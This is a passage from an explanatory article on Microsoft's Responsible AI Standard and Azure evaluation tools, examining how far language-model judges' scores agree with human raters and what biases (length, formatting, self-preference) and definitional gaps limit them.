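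Sameki told InfoQ that completing Microsoft's impact assessment form could show a team that it needed a fairness or reliability tool. On her account, the assessment guides the choice of measurements. A groundedness score cannot replace the assessment, because a perfectly grounded assistant might still serve a purpose the company should not pursue.

Goal A5, human oversight, involves testing people as well as software. The team names those responsible for the system and checks, under realistic conditions, whether they can interpret its behaviour and override it. Those people must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. A high average score could make this harder, because an employee who knows that 98% of the insurer's answers are sound may read the next one less carefully.

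Other goals require a decision or a prepared procedure. Under RS1, a team must decide what error rate is acceptable, and no evaluator can make that decision. Under RS2, it must record how long it would take to withdraw a faulty version everywhere. Under T3, it must tell people they are dealing with an AI system when this is not obvious. The privacy, security and accessibility goals refer teams to separate company rules.

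Microsoft still uses a good deal of human judgement. In the year to June 2026, it supported nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features and more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses. The evaluation of Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, involved over 250 clinicians as well as automated tests. The team also used a published framework to select credible health sources, which groundedness testing alone would not have done.

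### Taking results to governance staff

Sameki presented two sessions on these tools at Microsoft's Ignite conference on 20 November 2024. One, a 45-minute session with Bird and three other speakers, covered responsible AI tools, including evaluations and monitoring. Microsoft lists the speakers but not who covered which subject, so the session's contents cannot be credited to Sameki alone.

The other was a 15-minute demonstration, "Explore AI Reports in Azure AI Foundry". According to Microsoft, it showed how developers could send details of an application to a central inventory. Governance, risk and compliance staff could then comment before deployment or audit an application already in use.

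An AI report would combine the business purpose, possible risks, information about the model, safety settings and evaluation results. Developers could export it as a PDF or a machine-readable list of the system's components. At the time, Microsoft offered the reports only in a private preview. It said they would help staff decide whether an application was ready for production "as part of AI impact assessments", though it did not cite the Standard.

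The reports are useful because the person who runs an evaluation often lacks the authority to stop a release, and a list of scores means little without the purpose and risks beside it. They fit later updates of an impact assessment better than its first version, because goal A1 requires staff to finish that version before there is an application to evaluate.

Sameki continued to work on this connection. Credo AI's *Interview With Mehrnoosh Sameki (Microsoft)*, an undated event about linking Credo AI's governance software to Azure AI Foundry, lists her as product lead for generative AI evaluation and governance. Credo AI promotes the link as a way to connect developers with compliance teams and shorten the time to production. It has an interest in that claim because it is Microsoft's partner, and its announcement gives no figures.

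### The Standard since 2022

Microsoft added requirements for generative AI to the Standard in 2023 and guidance on matters such as persistent memory and agents in 2024 and 2025. It then rebuilt the whole document, according to its transparency report of 1 September 2026. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams took part.

The new version has one chapter for AI that Microsoft develops and another for other companies' applications that it deploys. The developer chapter distinguishes between models, platform services and applications. Core requirements apply to everything in a category, while scenario requirements cover cases such as agents or emotionally sensitive conversations. The numbered goals discussed above belong to the 2022 version, and Microsoft summarises the new requirements without matching them to the old numbers.

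Microsoft now groups the requirements under map, measure and manage, three functions from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework. These correspond roughly to Bird's identify, measure and mitigate. In the report, teams carry out all three functions again after release, using logs, user feedback and reported incidents, so monitoring is no longer a separate fourth step.

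## How far can scores given by a language model be trusted?

A company that measures an application before release and monitors it afterwards bases its decisions on scores, most of which come from a language model. This works only if the model grades roughly as a careful person would. Microsoft researchers tested that assumption on a small scale in 2023, and others have since tested it on a larger scale.

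### Microsoft's checks against human labels

*A Framework for Automated Measurement of Responsible AI Harms* (Magooda, Helyar and colleagues, 2023) described a method much like the one behind Azure AI Studio's risk metrics, with GPT-4 as both the simulated user and the judge. Its 17 authors, all of whom worked at Microsoft, include Sarah Bird but not Sameki.

To check GPT-4's grading, the researchers had both people and GPT-4 score 266 answers for groundedness from 1 to 5. The scores matched exactly for 60% of the answers, were within one point for 80.5%, and were within two points for 93.6%. They differed by at least three points for the remaining answers, about 17 in all.

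The 60% is hard to interpret because the researchers had not yet measured how often two people would agree. Some of the disagreement may also come from vague instructions. They resembled the ones Azure AI Studio used in 2024, but they let GPT-4 give any whole number from 1 to 5 if the source did not settle whether an answer was true.

The researchers also compared three unnamed models. Model 1 reproduced song lyrics in 45.8% of tests, compared with 17.9% for each of the others. Models 2 and 3 had identical defect rates for songs, books and news, which the researchers took as a hint that their test set might need improving.

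They warned that a defect rate of 0% means only that a system failed none of the tests. GPT-4 sometimes graded the same answer differently on different runs, so they had it grade each answer several times, for example five or seven, and took the most common result. As a precaution, they advised readers to treat the measured amount of harmful content as a lower bound, because missing a harm is usually worse than raising a false alarm. The true amount could still be lower, because they had also seen GPT-4 justify a score by citing text that did not exist, which could push the measured rate up.

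Microsoft describes a later check in its transparency note on the safety evaluations, which by then used GPT-4o. For each content risk, people and the model rated the severity of 500 short English texts from 0 to 7. Microsoft reports a high rate of approximate matches for sexual and self-harm content and a lower rate for violence and hate, but gives no percentages. The people and the model also followed different guidelines, which had diverged most for hate and unfairness.

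Microsoft counted matches between human and model scores at three tolerances: exact, within one level, and within two levels. The two looser tolerances can hide important disagreements. Under the default threshold, a 3 passes and a 4 is a defect, so a person and a model whose scores differ by one level can disagree about whether a response is a defect.

### Agreement in later studies

Raw agreement can make a judge look better than it is. If a person and a model each passed 80% of answers at random, they would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ), where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If the two agreed on 84% of answers, κ would be (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

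*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), a study from the chipmaker NVIDIA, compared 54 models with human raters on 1,994 answers to questions about documents. Three trained raters scored each answer against a reference answer, and the models did the same. Agreement between pairs of human raters averaged a kappa of 0.801. Half of the models agreed with the raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another.

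That is a strong result for the better judges, but they all had a correct answer to compare with. So it supports Azure's similarity metric more than its groundedness or safety metrics. The other 27 models fell short, so a company cannot assume that the judge it deploys will be good enough.

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) reports a closer test of groundedness, from a competition for RAG systems. GPT-4o and human assessors judged whether a cited passage fully, partly or not at all supported a sentence. On 6,742 sentences that people judged from scratch, GPT-4o's labels matched theirs 56% of the time. GPT-4o was more lenient, finding no support for 18% of the sentences, while the assessors found none for 35%.

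But the assessors were not always right. Another person rechecked a sample of 537 disagreements. For those from the from-scratch condition, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31%. Some assessors had missed supporting text in the middle of a passage, or had apparently relied on what they already knew. GPT-4o sometimes ignored the end of a sentence, and in one case it failed to distinguish police from security specialists. One person's recheck cannot settle who was right overall, but it shows that low agreement is not always due to errors by the model.

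GPT-4o did better at ranking whole systems. Across the 45 competing systems, the rank correlation between its scores and the human ones (Kendall's τ) was above 0.79, which means that, ignoring ties, about 90% of pairs of systems were in the same order in both rankings. The insurer can therefore put more trust in a clear difference between two versions of its assistant than in the score of any single answer. Small differences are less certain, because systems with similar scores are most likely to swap places.

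### Length, formatting and self-preference

Random errors tend to cancel out over many answers, but a consistent preference does not. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of answers that an unbiased judge should have called a tie. In some pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. In others, both answers had the same content, but one used Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points. The scores below are the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it chose the other.

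| Judge | Longer answer | Formatted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

The length test used only 50 pairs, so GPT-4o's −0.04 is a difference of two pairs. The formatting bias is much larger, and readers do not seem to share it. In a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while four of the five model judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. On 400 ordinary chat comparisons, the best combination of judge and instructions matched human preferences 71% of the time.

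Azure's evaluators score one answer at a time, so the effect may be larger or smaller there. Even so, if the insurer told its assistant to use bullet points and the coherence score rose, the developers should check whether the answers themselves had improved.

Judges may also favour their own writing. This is difficult to measure because a good model may deserve its high marks. *Play Favorites*, by Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues at Amazon (2025), addresses this by collecting human scores for 5,364 answers from nine models, which also served as the judges. In simplified form, its equation is J = a + βH + γS, where J is the judge's score, H is the human score, S is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 if not, and γ is the bonus the judge gives its own work. For example, if a = 0, β = 0.8 and γ = 0.25, and two answers both have a human score of 0.5, the judge gives its own answer 0.65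 and the other 0.4.

γ was positive for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and close to zero for two older Claude models, while Llama 3 8B marked down its own answers. The human scores were an imperfect basis for comparison. All three raters gave the same score 81% of the time, but their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.28, partly because most answers scored highly.

A judge can favor its own answers even when it answers only narrow yes-or-no questions. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas. When an answer failed a criterion, a judge could be over 50% more likely to mark it as passing if the answer was its own. On a medical benchmark with 5,000 conversations, the bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. A majority vote of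 five judges from different families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

A more capable judge is not necessarily fairer. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge of computer code in the study, at 97%, but it was about 20 times as likely to overlook a failure in its own code as in code by unrelated models. GPT-5 made few mistakes, so that ratio compares small numbers. Self-preference matters most when the insurer is choosing a model. If GPT-4o is the judge, a comparison between GPT-4o and another supplier's model may favor GPT-4o. When both versions of the assistant run on the same model, much of the bias should cancel out.

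### Fox's safety evaluation

In February 2025, Pamela Fox, who worked at Microsoft, published evaluation results for her two open-source RAG applications on her blog. One used Azure AI Search and the other used PostgreSQL. In a run of 200 simulated hostile questions, which took about 45 minutes, every answer scored low or very low on all four content risks.

Fox said the result gave her confidence in the application, and it is good evidence that harmful answers to such questions are rare. But even with a perfect judge, an application that failed on 1.5% of such questions would have about a 5% chance of answering 200 of them without a failure (0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

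She then compared two models in the PostgreSQL application. The OpenAI model (GPT-4o in her text, GPT-4o mini in her table) again had no failures. With the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, 97.5% of answers were acceptable for hate and unfairness and 99% for violence. If she again used 200 questions, that is five failures for hate and unfairness and two for violence. These counts alone are weak evidence that the models differ, because if both were equally likely to fail, all five hate and unfairness failures would still come from the same model one time in 16.

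Fox used the scores to find the handful of failed answers among the 200, then found the fault by reading them. Each time, the application had said it did not know how to answer but then recommended matching products, which could look like approval of a hateful or violent request. She concluded that the Llama model would need better instructions or a separate safety filter.

### Faults that ready-made metrics miss

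Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach a course on evaluating AI products, advise against relying on scores such as helpfulness and coherence. In hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, they write that generic evaluations "create false confidence" when teams use them to measure quality. One of their examples is an estate agent's assistant that offers property viewings when none are available, an error it could make in messages that are fluent and relevant.

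They recommend that someone who knows the users read at least 30 complete interactions and note whatever went wrong, then continue to about 100 with a model's help. The team then groups the notes into types of failure, fixes the easy ones and builds a pass-or-fail test for each important one that remains. Where code cannot check for a failure, they suggest labelling 100 to 200 examples by hand and setting some aside for a final test of the judge.

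That test should measure both what share of real failures the judge catches and what share of good answers it passes. Suppose the insurer builds a judge to detect promises of cover that the policy does not mention, and it catches 80% of them and passes 95% of good answers. If 40 of 1,000 answers contain such a promise, the judge flags 32 of those and 48 good ones. The reported failure rate is then 8% when the true rate is 4%, and most of the flagged answers are good.

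The team can use the judge's known error rates to correct the failure rate. If F is the share of answers flagged, C the share of failures caught and G the share of good answers passed, the true failure rate is (F + G − 1)/(C + G − 1). Here that is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.04. The correction doesn't identify which 48 answers the judge flagged wrongly.

This criticism applies only partly to Azure AI Studio, because customers can write custom evaluators and Microsoft's documentation recommends manual checks before automated ones. People still have to do the reading and labelling, though, and a small team could manage that for only a few faults. Husain and Shankar call their advice "sharp opinions" drawn from experience, and they accept that generic scores can help a team find answers worth reading. Fox used her safety scores in much the same way.

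They also consider it usually fine for the same model to write the answers and judge them, provided that its scores agree with human labels. The results of Pombal and colleagues suggest that when a company is choosing between models, the labelled examples should also include answers from each of them. Otherwise, the check against human labels may miss a bias towards one model.

### Deciding what "hateful" or "grounded" means

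A judge can agree perfectly with human raters and still measure the wrong thing if they share a poor definition. In *Position* (2025), Wallach, Desai and colleagues argue that evaluating generative AI resembles measuring ideology or democracy in the social sciences. People disagree about what such concepts mean, and nobody can observe them directly. Wallach, a Microsoft researcher, also co-wrote the 2023 paper, which warned that a poorly constructed definition could produce nonsensical or harmful measurements.

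The researchers separate four things that developers often confuse: the broad idea, an explicit definition, the instrument that applies the definition, and the resulting scores. To measure text that demeans social groups, a team would first choose the groups and list what to look for, such as comparing people to animals or to a disease. It would then write instructions for human labellers or a model. Members of the groups could criticise the list without knowing any machine learning, for example by pointing out that it omits calling disabled people "inspirational".

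Microsoft's definition of hate and unfairness includes religion, sexual orientation and ability. But according to the same note, the metric covers only some groups defined by gender and by race, ancestry, ethnicity or nationality, and does not cover disability, sexuality or religion. A good score is therefore little evidence of how an application treats a religious minority. Microsoft describes its concepts of sexual, violent and self-harm-related content as even less developed.

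Scoring groundedness also requires deciding how much inference to allow. If an insurance policy covers "personal belongings" and the assistant tells a customer that a stolen camera is covered, one rater may accept the inference and another may want the policy to mention cameras. The insurer has to choose a standard before it can say that either rater, or the model, is wrong.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, examined what happens when raters must pick a single answer even though more than one is reasonable. They used five commercial models to rate the toxicity of text. The judge that looked best under the usual comparison with one "correct" label performed 34% worse than the judge they chose by allowing for several reasonable ratings.

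Wallach and her colleagues argue that labelled data is only one kind of evidence about whether an evaluation works. Developers who already check against labels, or who think their evaluations work well enough, could also test whether a score for demeaning text differs from one for general negativity, and whether it fits other known facts, such as what users complain about. The insurer could check whether answers with low groundedness scores lead to more complaints.

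Microsoft accepts much of this in its documentation, where it says that grading instructions need an agreed, concrete definition and that the model should apply them as human experts would. Customers can follow that advice for the quality metrics and their own evaluators, but they have to rely largely on Microsoft's definitions for the risk metrics because they cannot see the full prompts.

### Simulated and real users

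Even a well-defined score describes only the conversations in the test. Magooda and colleagues acknowledged that a model playing the user may behave unrealistically and may not write the way some demographic groups do. A test could then underestimate the harm to those groups.

According to the guidance on hamel.dev, simulated data cannot show how common a fault is in real use. It is least reliable for specialised documents, less common languages and high-stakes subjects, where models miss important details. An insurer has reason to worry about all three. For example, a simulated customer might ask only whether a policy covers a cancelled flight, while a real one might describe a missed connection, a sick child and two overlapping policies in one message.

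Simulation is still useful before release, when there are no real conversations to test, and for dangerous requests that real users seldom make. Microsoft offers its simulators to customers who have no test data. Husain and Shankar suggest making simulated requests more varied by first listing the ways requests differ. The insurer could combine policy types, claim types and levels of complexity, and have a model write a question for each combination. Once customers start using the assistant, the team should compare the simulated questions with the ones customers ask.

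### Human review

Microsoft tells customers not to rely on the safety evaluations alone, and says a human decision maker should review the results before deployment. It warns that the model may rate a highly violent response as "very low", and that the tests do not replace manual red teaming for a particular application and its users.

The usefulness of human review depends on how people carry it out. In the study by Thakur and colleagues, agreement between people and GPT-4o rose from 56% to 72% when the assessors could see the model's label first. The topics also differed, and some assessors may have corrected real mistakes, but others may have just gone along with the model. Reviewers who give a thumbs up or down to a score they can see face the same temptation.

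The insurer's reviewers should therefore grade a sample of answers before they see the model's scores. The sample should include answers that passed, because reviewers who look only at flagged answers will find the false alarms but none of the faults the model missed.
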